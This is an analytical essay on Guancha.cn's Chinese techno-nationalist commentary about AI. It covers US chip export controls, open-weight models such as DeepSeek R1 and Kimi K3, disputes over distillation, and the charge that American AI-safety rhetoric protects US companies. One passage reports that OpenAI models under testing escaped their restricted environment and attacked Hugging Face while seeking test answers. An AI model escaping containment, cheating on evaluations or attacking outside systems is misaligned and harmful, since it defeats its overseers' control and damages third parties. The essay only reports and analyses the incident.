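# Guancha.cn and the Chinese techno-nationalist view of AI

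## What Guancha is and who writes for it

Guancha.cn (观察者网, "Observer Net") is a Chinese-language news and commentary site based in Shanghai. The venture capitalist Eric X. Li founded it in 2012. Much of its writing on technology reflects Chinese techno-nationalism, the view that technological strength determines a nation's power and safety, and that technical progress is therefore a national task. Its writers treat artificial intelligence largely as a contest between China and the United States.

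Export controls are US rules that restrict the sale to China of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related technology. Chinese writers often call them a blockade. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and the most powerful chips for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, counts this as one of two shocks to Chinese AI developers that year. The other was ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched a month later. Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China, five years after their government launched a comprehensive AI plan.

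Users can reach a closed model, such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, only through its owner's service, and the owner keeps its inner workings and training methods secret, as Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* explains. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model, which Chinese texts usually call open source. Most Chinese models are open-weight, and Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) estimates that they have about 90% of an American model's capabilities and cost less. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American AI companies want the US government to regulate Chinese use of it.

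Guancha's contributors use these materials to argue that the chip controls have spurred Chinese progress, that open models are China's answer to closed American ones, and that American talk of AI safety often protects American firms.

### Founder, owners and standing

Li, a Shanghai native born in 1968, studied at Berkeley and Stanford and later earned a doctorate in political science at Fudan University in Shanghai. In 1999 he set up Chengwei Capital, a fund that has invested more than $2 billion in over 100 companies, including AInnovation, a Chinese AI company, and StarFive, which designs chips on an open standard called RISC-V. Li also sits on the board of the association that maintains that standard. Guancha's founder therefore has money in industries the site covers, though this doesn't show that his holdings influence its coverage.

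Abroad, Li is better known as a defender of China's political system. In a 2013 TED talk he argued that one-party rule had given China a meritocratic government, and in 2020 he called Xi Jinping a "good emperor" in *Foreign Policy*. According to Palladium's *China's Exit to Year Zero*, before backing Guancha he helped fund Anti-CNN, a website that grew out of anger at Western coverage of China before the 2008 Beijing Olympics.

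Guancha belongs to a company, Shanghai Guanchazhe Information Technology, and the Shanghai Chunqiu Development Strategy Research Institute. The institute opened a forerunner, "Social Observer", in 2010. Zhang Weiwei, a Fudan professor who has advised Xi, is considered a co-founder and is the site's most prominent academic contributor. In 2011 he defended a "Chinese model" against liberal democracy in a debate with the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama, which Guancha covered prominently. Foreign think tanks cite his commentaries on the site when they try to work out what the Chinese elite is thinking.

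The site's slogan is 中国关怀 全球视野, roughly "Chinese concerns, global vision". *The Economist* called it "a nationalist website" in 2021, an article in *The Conversation* in 2024 called it "ultra-nationalist", and Zihao Chen of University College London found "very conservative political attitudes" in it. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group that studies Chinese influence, ranked it among China's most popular and influential online portals. According to *The Economist*, Guancha created a hashtag to mock a White House statement, and the posts that followed drew more than 300 million views. That figure counts social-media views and is weak evidence of how many people read the site itself.

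Private ownership gives Guancha only limited editorial freedom. In 2021 the Chinese government moved to bar private capital from the news business, and Chenyang Song, in a 2025 book on online nationalism, finds that the site generally reflects a pro-government perspective. Guancha seems to be free to choose its tone and to urge the government on. Palladium describes a similar arrangement for bloggers who write on finance and development. Party officials read them to learn what people think of policy, and censors usually spare them. One such blogger, who writes as Shenzhen Ningnanshan, warned the leadership in 2018 against a property market that squeezes ordinary people to enrich a few capitalists. Censors presumably tolerate this kind of criticism because the critics are asking the Party to do more of what it already professes.

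### The Industrial Party

Commentators from the Industrial Party (工业党) began writing for Guancha in 2013, and much of the site's coverage of technology reflects their outlook. The Industrial Party is a loose online movement, not a political party, whose members measure national progress by industry and engineering. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Glossary* traces it to message boards of the mid-2000s, where young men with technical training argued over the machines in science fiction novels, the details of industrial policy and the latest Chinese weapons. They prized exhaustive statistics and an unemotional tone.

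Zhong Qing, an electrical engineer, and Chen Jing (陈经) had an early quarrel about how open China's economy should be, though both wanted the country to speed up its industrial and technical development. According to Palladium, Chen supported the official policy of the time, which combined foreign investment, cheap manufacturing for export, and market competition in certain sectors. Zhong wanted the state to protect key sectors and aim for a technological lead over the West, and he predicted that the economy would collapse otherwise.

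Zhong published his side of the argument in 2005 as a book, *Scrub Dishes or Study?* The title refers to a Chinese student who goes to America and washes dishes for quick cash instead of paying for an education. Zhong thought China had made the same choice by joining the World Trade Organization. According to Palladium, history has vindicated him. That is generous, since the predicted collapse never came, though policy did move a good way in his direction. Still, the metaphor is clearly relevant to the chip controls of 2022, because a country that buys its advanced chips abroad can lose access to them overnight.

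Palladium says the nationalist writer Wang Xiaodong gave the movement its name in hindsight, but the Center for Strategic Translation says the movement's members chose it themselves. Perhaps Wang coined the name and the members adopted it.

The movement has no common position on the usual political questions. According to the Center for Strategic Translation, the movement's commentators include communists and democrats, and advocates of both freer markets and stronger planning. They all believe that such choices are technical questions to be settled by measurement, and that appeals to morality or philosophy are really appeals to emotion. They also fear falling behind, because they think that the nation that makes a discovery benefits from it first and that nations that lag will suffer, as China did at the hands of foreign powers in what Chinese writers call the century of humiliation. Someone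 who starts from these premises will ask which country any American statement about AI strengthens.

AI fits easily into the program. In *The Future Is on China's Side*, Shenzhen Ningnanshan lists AI among the industries in which China can leapfrog the West, and gives state planning as one reason, since the United States has nothing like the State Council's AI development plan, which runs to 2030. Xi Jinping's emphasis on advanced technology resembles what the message boards were discussing twenty years ago. It is unknown whether those discussions led to his emphasis, and Palladium allows that officials and bloggers may have arrived at the idea separately.

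The writer Afra Wang thinks the outlook is losing influence. In the interview *Afra Wang on "The Morning Star of Lingao"* (Kuo, 2026), she discusses a novel that many authors wrote together online about time travelers who start an industrial revolution in Ming-dynasty Hainan. The host, Kaiser Kuo, calls it the founding text of the Industrial Party. Wang says China is "a postindustrial party society now". Ten years ago, in her account, young Chinese admired people who pushed themselves hard and optimized everything. She says that they are now tired, the "bubble burst", and the mainstream wish is to "lie flat" and avoid work without getting fired.

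This is a well-placed observer's impression of attitudes to work, without survey figures behind it. A young programmer can refuse overtime and still enjoy reading that a Chinese model has caught up with an American one. Wang may therefore be right about young people but wrong, so far, about the commentary. Palladium was already describing disillusioned urban professionals and a Party drifting from industry toward finance some years earlier, and the Industrial Party's themes have largely persisted since. Kuo's program notes place the Industrial Party's logic within current Party policy, under the slogan "new quality productive forces".

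### The kinds of text

Guancha's articles on AI vary widely in how the site produces them and whose opinion they express. The most routine are staff reports, which are usually short and based on a story from a foreign news outlet. Essays on technology appear under a collective byline, Xinzhi Guanchasuo (心智观察所), so readers can attribute the argument to the site but not to a particular person. Signed columns give an individual's opinion, and the main columnist on AI is Xiong Jie (熊节). Guancha also publishes interviews with academics, some of whom are more cautious about AI than the columnists, and no single columnist or academic speaks for the site.

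Other portals republish much of this material, which can be identified by a Guancha byline or credit. An opinion that sounds like Guancha may well come from somewhere else, and the staff digest of foreign news is a common form in the Chinese press. Li's *美媒:越来越多硅谷企业正依托中国开源AI模型进行开发* ("US media: more and more Silicon Valley companies are building on Chinese open-source AI models") is an example from Huanqiu, the website of the state-run *Global Times*. It retold a story from the American broadcaster NBC, and its headline borrowed a quotation calling the Chinese the real innovators in AI. Li did name the American researcher who said so, and told readers that NBC had interviewed about 15 founders, engineers, investors and other experts.

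### A staff report from July 2026

On July 31, 2026, Guancha published *美媒承认：中国开源AI崛起，美国暴露"盲区"* ("US media admit: China's open-source AI is rising, exposing America's 'blind spot'"), based on a story that the American business channel CNBC had run the day before. The Chinese company Moonshot had released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K3, earlier that month, and politicians in Washington were talking of a crackdown on Chinese AI.

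The headline presents the news story as an admission, but the words "admit" and "blind spot" don't appear in the text below it. Four of the eight short paragraphs are attributed to CNBC. The other four (the opening, the lesson of a security incident, a passage on chip controls and a set of usage figures) have no attribution, so a reader cannot tell whether they are CNBC's reporting or Guancha's interpretation. The article quotes no individuals. People who doubt that a ban on Chinese models would work are identified only as industry insiders.

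The events are well documented, so Guancha's report can be checked against them. It opens with American technology companies warning that users at home and around the world could come to depend on Chinese technology. Further down, it cites an open letter that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, organized with support from Microsoft and Meta. But according to Fortune's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open weight AI models after Kimi* (2026), the letter did not mention China or Moonshot. Its signatories appealed to American competitiveness. Some of them may have warned about China elsewhere, and the worry is easy to infer from the letter, but Guancha's readers would take the warning to be the letter's message.

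Guancha also left out what the signatories conceded. In the text that Microsoft (2026) published, they wrote that open weights "carry real and distinct risks": once a developer has released the weights it loses control of them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The omission is more striking because China's state news agency reported the passage. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) covers the risks and the signatories' case against a ban, and also their view that distillation is a widely used technique which lawmakers should not confuse with unlawful copying. Guancha's report does not touch on distillation, the practice at the center of American complaints about Chinese models. And Xinhua lists OpenAI among the 32 signatories. Guancha does not, and OpenAI's support for open weights would have blurred its contrast between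 open China and closed America. (Xinhua was writing in English for foreigners, Guancha in Chinese for a home audience, and CNBC may have made some of these cuts first.)

The account of the security incident is more accurate. Models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack, the safety mechanisms of some closed models hindered the analysis, and it completed the work with a Chinese open model. This matches the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), which adds that the Chinese model was GLM 5.2, from the company Z.ai, and that the American models could not tell an attacker from a defender.

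Guancha left out the reason for the attack, which was that OpenAI's models were looking for the answers to tests its staff were giving them. That detail makes the episode a story about AI systems that cheat and escape, which is a worry about advanced AI whoever builds it and whether or not the weights are open. The only lesson Guancha drew was that people were now rethinking the view that closed models are safer. The episode does support that lesson, at least for defenders who need a tool that will not refuse their requests.

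The usage figures come from OpenRouter, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes as a major marketplace where developers can access hundreds of competing models. Guancha reported that in one week at the end of June, Chinese models had 48% of OpenRouter's traffic, up from 20% a year before, while the American share had fallen from 74% to 32%. Axios also reported that companies were moving to cheaper Chinese models even before Kimi K3. But the American share fell by 42 points while the Chinese share rose by 28, and Guancha did not explain where the other 14 points went.

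A marketplace built for switching between models also attracts the customers most willing to switch. Spending records give a different sense of scale. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), published four weeks after Guancha's report, cites data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending on AI. Of the customers paying for AI in July, 6.1% paid for platforms that offer open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated.

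## The argument that US chip controls made Chinese AI stronger

Guancha's contributors argue that the American chip controls are self-defeating. The shortage of advanced chips forces engineers at Chinese AI companies to get more out of each chip, and it gives Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have gone to Nvidia. The AI companies then release the weights of their efficient new models, and developers around the world adopt them because they are cheap and easy to modify. On this account, the United States ends up with fewer customers and a stronger competitor. The argument fits the Industrial Party's existing views, since Zhong Qing wanted the Chinese state to protect key sectors long before the American controls began to shield Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition.

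### DeepSeek R1 as the standard example

In January 2025 a small Chinese company called DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Nvidia's share price plunged on reports that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI at a tenth of the cost. The following month Guancha's columnist Xiong Jie and the Brazilian sociologist Sérgio Amadeu tied R1's success to the chip controls. The article was Xiong and Amadeu's *DeepSeek为什么要开源?* (2025), or "Why does DeepSeek want to be open source?" (DeepSeek's own model translated it, and Guancha's editors polished the result.)

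Xiong and Amadeu begin with an earlier model, DeepSeek V2, released in May 2024. Developers pay for AI by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word, and V2 cost 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventh of the price of a comparable model from Meta. Xiong and Amadeu attribute the low price to the chip shortage, saying that because DeepSeek could not get the best chips, its team changed the model's architecture, tried new procedures and did a great deal of applied mathematics. They say R1 cost 16 yuan per million tokens, compared with 438 for OpenAI's model, and that its training cost was between a tenth and a twentieth of OpenAI's.

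The price gap is weaker evidence of efficiency than it looks, because a price also reflects how much profit the seller wants. The innovation that Xiong and Amadeu discuss at most length also doesn't look like an answer to a chip shortage. Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked examples. DeepSeek skipped that stage with R1-Zero, a sibling of R1. Instead, the model attempted problems, and training adjusted it to increase a numerical reward for success. This reduces the need for worked examples, but trial and error can use a lot of computing.

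Beyond efficiency, Xiong and Amadeu care about who leads in AI, because the leader influences global standards and can steer the technology toward social and political ends. They see open source as China's bid to lead, and as a way to spread power more fairly. With R1's weights, a small company or a poorer country can build a "sovereign AI" without handing its data to an American corporation, and they report that India and Indonesia had already started. Their argument is as much left-wing as nationalist, and they end by calling on governments to reduce the power of the technology giants.

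They were also more careful than many people writing about R1 at the time. They rejected the idea that Nvidia's fall marked the end of American leadership, and wrote that China still depended on advanced chips and that open source could not supply them. They predicted that catching up in domestic chips was "only a matter of time", since the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could already make 7-nanometer chips and could probably make 5-nanometer ones.

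### Kimi K3 and the versions of 2026

In July 2026 Guancha published an essay under the collective byline Xinzhi Guanchasuo on why the United States wants to ban Chinese open-source AI. The essay described R1 and Moonshot's new Kimi K3 as open-weight models that had come close to the best in the world.

These writers are less interested in chips than in users. In semiconductors, smartphones and the internet, they argue, a few companies made the first breakthroughs, and latecomers then caught up through engineering, lower costs and larger markets. In their view, whoever gets the technology into the widest use wins. American AI companies spend billions on training and need scarcity to earn the money back, so they keep their models closed. Chinese companies release theirs openly, which loses them some revenue but attracts developers who build on their work. The United States won the internet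 age by letting the world use what it had created, and the writers think China could now do the same with AI.

The internet is an awkward precedent, though. The essay names Microsoft and Apple among the companies that grew rich on the open internet, but earlier it uses Windows and iOS as examples of closed platforms whose owners captured the most commercial value. Both descriptions are fair, because the protocols were open but much of the money went to companies that controlled products built on them. If AI follows that pattern, Chinese models could spread everywhere while the profits go to whoever runs them for customers, which may well be an American cloud company.

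Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, gave a more guarded version of the argument in August 2026. Feng Xue, interviewing Cai for Guancha, asked whether further restrictions would make China's AI industry ever stronger, using 倒逼, a common Chinese verb for forcing improvement through pressure. In the English text, Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai answers that such an effect "is possible, but it is not automatic". Cai expects higher costs at first, then a push to replace American products, and a leap in capability only after a long process, if at all. The pressure could entrench the gap if Chinese companies respond by duplicating each other's work or making poor substitutes.

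Cai does expect further pressure to backfire in one respect. Chinese developers have so far been trying to catch up with closed American models. Restrictions on Chinese models could turn this into a competition between global ecosystems, in which the speed and reach of adoption matter as well as capability. Cai believes this is what the US government fears most. He says Nvidia and other American chip companies share part of this worry, because they think cutting China off will speed up the development of Chinese chips and they will lose revenue and influence over standards.

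But Cai also says that Chinese models still trail, and notes that Moonshot acknowledges this in its technical report on K3. The most obvious obstacle is advanced chips, including their manufacture, memory and supporting software. Chinese institutions also use inconsistent data standards and find it hard to share data, and the country lacks specialists in chip architecture and basic algorithms. Many industrial applications work but are not yet reliable, and foreign customers worry about security and intellectual property.

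### Whether the controls slowed Chinese labs

The argument fits poorly with what DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said. In an interview in July 2024, six months before R1, Liang said that money had never been the company's problem, but that the ban on advanced chips was. Xiong and Amadeu quote this remark themselves. They also quote Liang as saying that Chinese innovation lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organize talented people. Neither remark credits the ban with any benefit. It is possible, as a defender of the argument could reply, that the ban ended up improving DeepSeek's work and that Liang naturally resented it anyway.

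Two years later, computing power was still scarce. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appealed to Chinese developers because they could reuse the result of one expensive query to an American model many times. Chinese companies had also got around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, so their recent models are poor evidence of what they can do without American hardware. On November 19, 2026, a new American rule began requiring licenses for large amounts of such computing.

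The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports the companies' expectations, as described by people familiar with them. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and thinks the interval could stretch to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and one person said the new rule could push the launch into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* gives an even bleaker forecast of the new restrictions' effect on Chinese developers.

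These forecasts are anonymous, and companies that want the rules relaxed have a reason to sound worried. Still, if shortages reliably made labs better, Moonshot would have less reason to expect a slowdown.

Z.ai also provides the best recent example for the argument. While GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, was running late, the company released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model a quarter of that size. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, it is the kind of efficiency Guancha's writers describe, although Z.ai still wants to build the bigger model.

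### The size of the gap

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lagged behind closed ones. Raschka counted back from the date a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a capability index.

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
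| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | United States | 175 |

By December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, while the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag grows every day without a new Chinese release, so it depends heavily on Moonshot's schedule.

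R1 does not stand out in the table. Meta's Llama had come closer to the frontier the year before, and Meta was free to buy all the chips it could afford. R1 presumably surprised people because of its price and country of origin. K3.1 Pro, however, is close to the frontier. When it became available in October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it beat every American model but one on another index, and that no open-weight model had ever scored so well against the frontier. But it was not especially cheap. Moonshot charged the same as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5, whereas Xiong and Amadeu reported a 27-fold difference for R1.

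The gap is larger by other measures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have lagged by four months on average since January 2026. The gap also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that draws on 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, so the private figure is probably the better guide to general ability. According to the post, the gap was smallest around the release of R1, whereas Raschka's figures show the leading Chinese models coming closer since then. Raschka also notes that American companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

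Cai is right that Chinese models still trail on all of these measures. But a gap of a few months is small for companies that have spent four years under export controls.

### How much China owes to distillation

Xinzhi Guanchasuo dismisses the American complaint about distillation as a psychological line of defense. It argues that Americans would rather believe China is only copying, which would leave the United States with its head start, than believe China has built its own research system and become a real competitor. That may describe how some Americans feel, but it doesn't rebut the complaint.

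The NSA, CISA and FBI made the charge official in September 2026 in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai drew billions of tokens out of American models, got around bans on Chinese users through a gray market of proxies, and made distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also say that DeepSeek used distillation to train R1. If so, part of the efficiency of R1, the argument's standard example, came from an American model.

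The agencies call distillation legitimate and useful, and *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry calls it common practice. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors, and the dispute is over whether Chinese companies broke such terms on a huge scale.

How much distillation contributed is harder to establish. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to further train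 one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They warned that too much distillation could stifle original innovation and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Xinzhi Guanchasuo's writers attribute this worry to American psychology, but some Chinese scientists evidently share it.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters' documents can't settle the disagreement, because they describe how researchers trained particular models, many of them small, but not how much distillation improved the flagship models.

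The delay of GLM-5.5 may be the best evidence of how much Z.ai relied on distillation. American companies have improved their safeguards against distillation, and one of The Business Times' sources said this was part of the reason for the delay. If that is correct, distillation was important to Z.ai's progress, but the company did not depend on it entirely, since it still managed to release GLM-5.4.

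Distillation also complicates the claim that scarcity forces efficiency. It saves computing, so a company short of chips has good reason to use it, but it requires a stronger model that someone else has already trained. A company that relies on distillation can follow the leaders closely and cheaply, but it will struggle to overtake them, and it replaces some of its dependence on American chips with dependence on American models.

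### American companies that use Chinese models

Guancha's writers have stronger evidence for their claim that open release wins users, and some of the best comes from American politicians who deplore this. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. The two Republican chairmen found that these models were widely used across the economy, which they attributed to low cost, easy customization and performance near the frontier. They conceded that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance.

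IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it estimates that replacing one of them could take six months.

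Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending records such as Ramp's probably understate the use of Chinese models. The chairmen say that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses and survive with help from state funds and subsidized computing. They expect users to have to pay later, and note that some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

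The chairmen want to alarm Congress, and they compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecom equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. But their account of adoption agrees with Xinzhi Guanchasuo's. The chairmen see a deliberate state strategy behind it, while Xinzhi Guanchasuo credits a practical Chinese view of technology and Liang has described open source as a matter of culture and honor. None of them traces open release to the chip shortage. The two could be linked, since a company without enough chips to serve the whole world has a good reason to let users run its models on their own machines. But Meta also gave away its weights without facing such a shortage.

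### Failing to stop China and helping China

Cai says K3 shows that the controls "failed to prevent Chinese models from approaching the global frontier". The evidence supports this, though Chinese companies were renting American chips abroad and learning from American models. Nobody can directly test the separate claim that the controls made Chinese AI stronger, because it depends on how Chinese AI would have developed by 2026 if Chinese companies could have bought as many Nvidia chips as they liked.

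For the controls to have made Chinese AI stronger, the efficiency gains they caused must more than make up for the computing power they took away. If a company has a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had, its engineers must become more than four times as efficient as they would have been without the controls. Improvements they would have made anyway, including some driven by price competition, don't count. Open release makes the argument harder to sustain, because American companies can apply the methods DeepSeek publishes to many more chips.

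The claim is more plausible for chipmakers than for AI companies. A ban on the leading foreign supplier protects domestic firms much as a tariff would, and Chinese chip firms now have customers they could not have won from Nvidia in open competition. An AI company could lose from this while the country gains in the long run, which is roughly the sequence Cai describes. But the benefit is still mostly a prediction. Four years after the first controls, Moonshot still depends on computing power overseas, and Cai still ranks advanced chips first among China's difficulties.

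The November rule should test the argument better than anything so far, because it targets the main legal way around the controls just as American companies are making distillation harder. If Moonshot and Z.ai keep up their old pace through 2027 on Chinese chips, Guancha will have a much stronger case. If Moonshot's releases slow to one a year and the gap widens, it will look as though the earlier controls did less harm than expected because Chinese companies could get around them.

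## The argument that American AI safety protects American companies

Americans who want to restrict Chinese models usually give safety as the reason. Xinzhi Guanchasuo addressed that reason in the same essay of July 23, 2026 that defended open models and dismissed the complaint about distillation. At the time, Trump administration officials were reportedly discussing whether to put Chinese AI labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American firms' dealings with listed organizations. The essay accepts that safety is a real problem but argues that it has also become a way to protect the leading companies, and that a small intellectual movement in Silicon Valley supplied the theory.

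### From Yudkowsky to a ban

Guancha's writers begin with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom they describe as enormously influential in American AI policy but hardly known in China. They stress that he is self-taught, never attended high school, and won his audience through a Harry Potter fan novel and LessWrong, the forum he founded. The community around the forum calls itself rationalist. The writers say its members expect AI to alter the course of civilization and therefore want the most advanced models controlled as strictly as nuclear weapons. They claim that many leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic share these beliefs.

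The writers think that rationalists present "America first" as universal reason and assume the most advanced AI belongs with American companies. People discuss guardrails when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a powerful closed model, but when a Chinese company releases an open model that is nearly as good, they discuss whether to stop it. The writers ask why, if AI is really so dangerous, Americans mostly argue about restricting competitors rather than every country, and who would decide which countries may use the controlled models.

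The writers compare this with the Cold War. Countries with nuclear weapons tried to keep others from getting them, because each new nuclear power reduced their advantage. But nuclear energy was infrastructure, and both superpowers exported it to win influence, the United States through its "Atoms for Peace" program and the Soviet Union through aid to its allies. The writers argue that Washington increasingly sees advanced AI as a weapon, while China treats it as a practical tool for every industry.

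The nuclear comparison supports the writers' argument less than it seems to. Civilian nuclear exports came with inspections, yet India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Peaceful and harmful uses are even harder to separate with an open-weight model, because the same file can help a company fix its software or a criminal break into it, and no inspector can check every copy. The writers fairly point out that attackers also get around closed models' guardrails quickly, but the owner of a closed model can at least repair the guardrail or cut off the attacker's access.

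### Yudkowsky wants American companies to stop too

The essay accuses rationalists of demanding a worldwide pause on open models while keeping quiet about the rapid development of closed ones. This is not true of Yudkowsky, who called in a 2023 essay for *Time* for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with "no exceptions, including for governments or militaries". He added that if the policy began in the United States, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. The warning in the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies to OpenAI too.

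The claim about Yudkowsky's influence on the companies is stronger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the same circles. *Anthropic CEO阿莫代最新访谈* (2026) ("Latest interview with Anthropic CEO Amodei"), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), mentions this. But Altman and Amodei took the warning and then founded companies to build the technology Yudkowsky wants nobody to build. The essay conflates the two positions, and the "America first" assumption it criticizes belongs to the companies.

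Yudkowsky's influence in Washington is harder to find. The push for restrictions came largely from security and trade officials, judging by the Axios reporting that Hu Xijin, a former editor of the *Global Times*, summarized two days before the Guancha essay. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office had considered warning companies against using Chinese models the year before, and the Commerce Department had circulated draft rules. The Treasury secretary talked about stolen intellectual property. None of these concerns depends on a theory of superintelligence. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", which may make it easier to treat Yudkowsky's fear of losing control and an intelligence officer's fear of a hidden backdoor as the same worry.

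The US government has also restricted American models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. Lawfare describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A government that only wanted to protect its leading companies would probably not have done this, but one that wanted to keep the strongest AI under American control might have. The order is therefore stronger evidence against the charge of protecting companies than against the charge of nationalism.

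### Who gains from restrictions

Closed AI labs have a large commercial motive to support a rule that would keep open models out of American data centers. Jinduan (锦缎), in *我们需要警惕一种情形* (2026) ("We need to guard against one scenario"), cites estimates by Hock Tan, the head of the chip company Broadcom, that open and closed models each process about half of the world's tokens, but closed models earn about $120 billion a year from them and open models about $30 billion. Closed models therefore earn roughly four times as much per token.

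Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had just become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, responded to Kimi K3 by suggesting that the government did not need evidence against Chinese models. He said soft guidance about possible backdoors, from a body such as the Federal Reserve, would create enough regulatory risk to make every regulated business back away. The remarks appear in IT之家's *OpenAI战略未来主管批Kimi K3开源* (2026) ("OpenAI's head of strategic futures criticizes Kimi K3's open release"), from the technology site IThome. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said Ball might be pursuing "regulatory capture", which means getting regulators to serve the companies they are supposed to regulate. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, made the same accusation. The journal Beijing Cultural Review interviewed the legal scholar Zheng Ge about the dispute in 文化纵横's *4700亿美元蒸发后，美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘*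 (2026) ("After $470 billion evaporates, America's real calculation in blocking Chinese AI is exposed"). The journal's editors wrote in the piece that safety anxiety had become a "regulatory moat" around closed models.

Ball's remarks are the best evidence for Xinzhi Guanchasuo's conclusion, but they fit poorly with its explanation. He called open-weight models "decelerationist" because they would discourage further investment in AI, a result Yudkowsky would welcome, though Ball also warned that a dangerous, self-replicating agent might one day escape from a lab. He said that K3 was very good and that distillation alone could not explain it, whereas the essay says Americans like him assume that any Chinese model near the frontier must be the product of theft.

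OpenAI had already urged the US government to ban DeepSeek in March 2025, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party could make DeepSeek manipulate its models. The American academics of the Internet Governance Project (2025) called this a "tiresome trope" that had already been used against Huawei and TikTok. Yet by July 28, 2026, OpenAI and Google had both signed Nvidia's letter supporting open weights, as Caixin (财新网) reported in *开闭源之争再起* (2026) ("The open-versus-closed dispute flares up again"), while Anthropic refused to sign.

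Anthropic therefore best fits the essay's description. Amodei supports chip controls on China and has compared selling it advanced chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In TMTPost's *Anthropic之恶* ("The evil of Anthropic"), the journalist Wang Hanxing points out that the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1, and that its gross margin may exceed 80%, excluding training costs and distributors' share. Investors will pay more for such a company if it has fewer competitors.

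Amodei told his critics on July 28 that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open models, but that nobody can take back a sufficiently powerful one after its release. Wang replies that Anthropic doesn't have to ask for a ban, because policy will turn against open models if the company keeps associating them with danger. By that reasoning, any warning about open models would count as lobbying, whether or not it was true. Wang also mentions industry insiders who say Anthropic is lobbying for restrictions. That would be much better evidence, but they are anonymous.

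The defenders of open models also have money at stake, since cloud companies profit from running Chinese models and Nvidia sells those companies the chips. Jinduan thinks that Sacks and his allies defend open models to keep the world's AI traffic on American hardware, and that both camps want the United States to control AI.

### The calls to slow down

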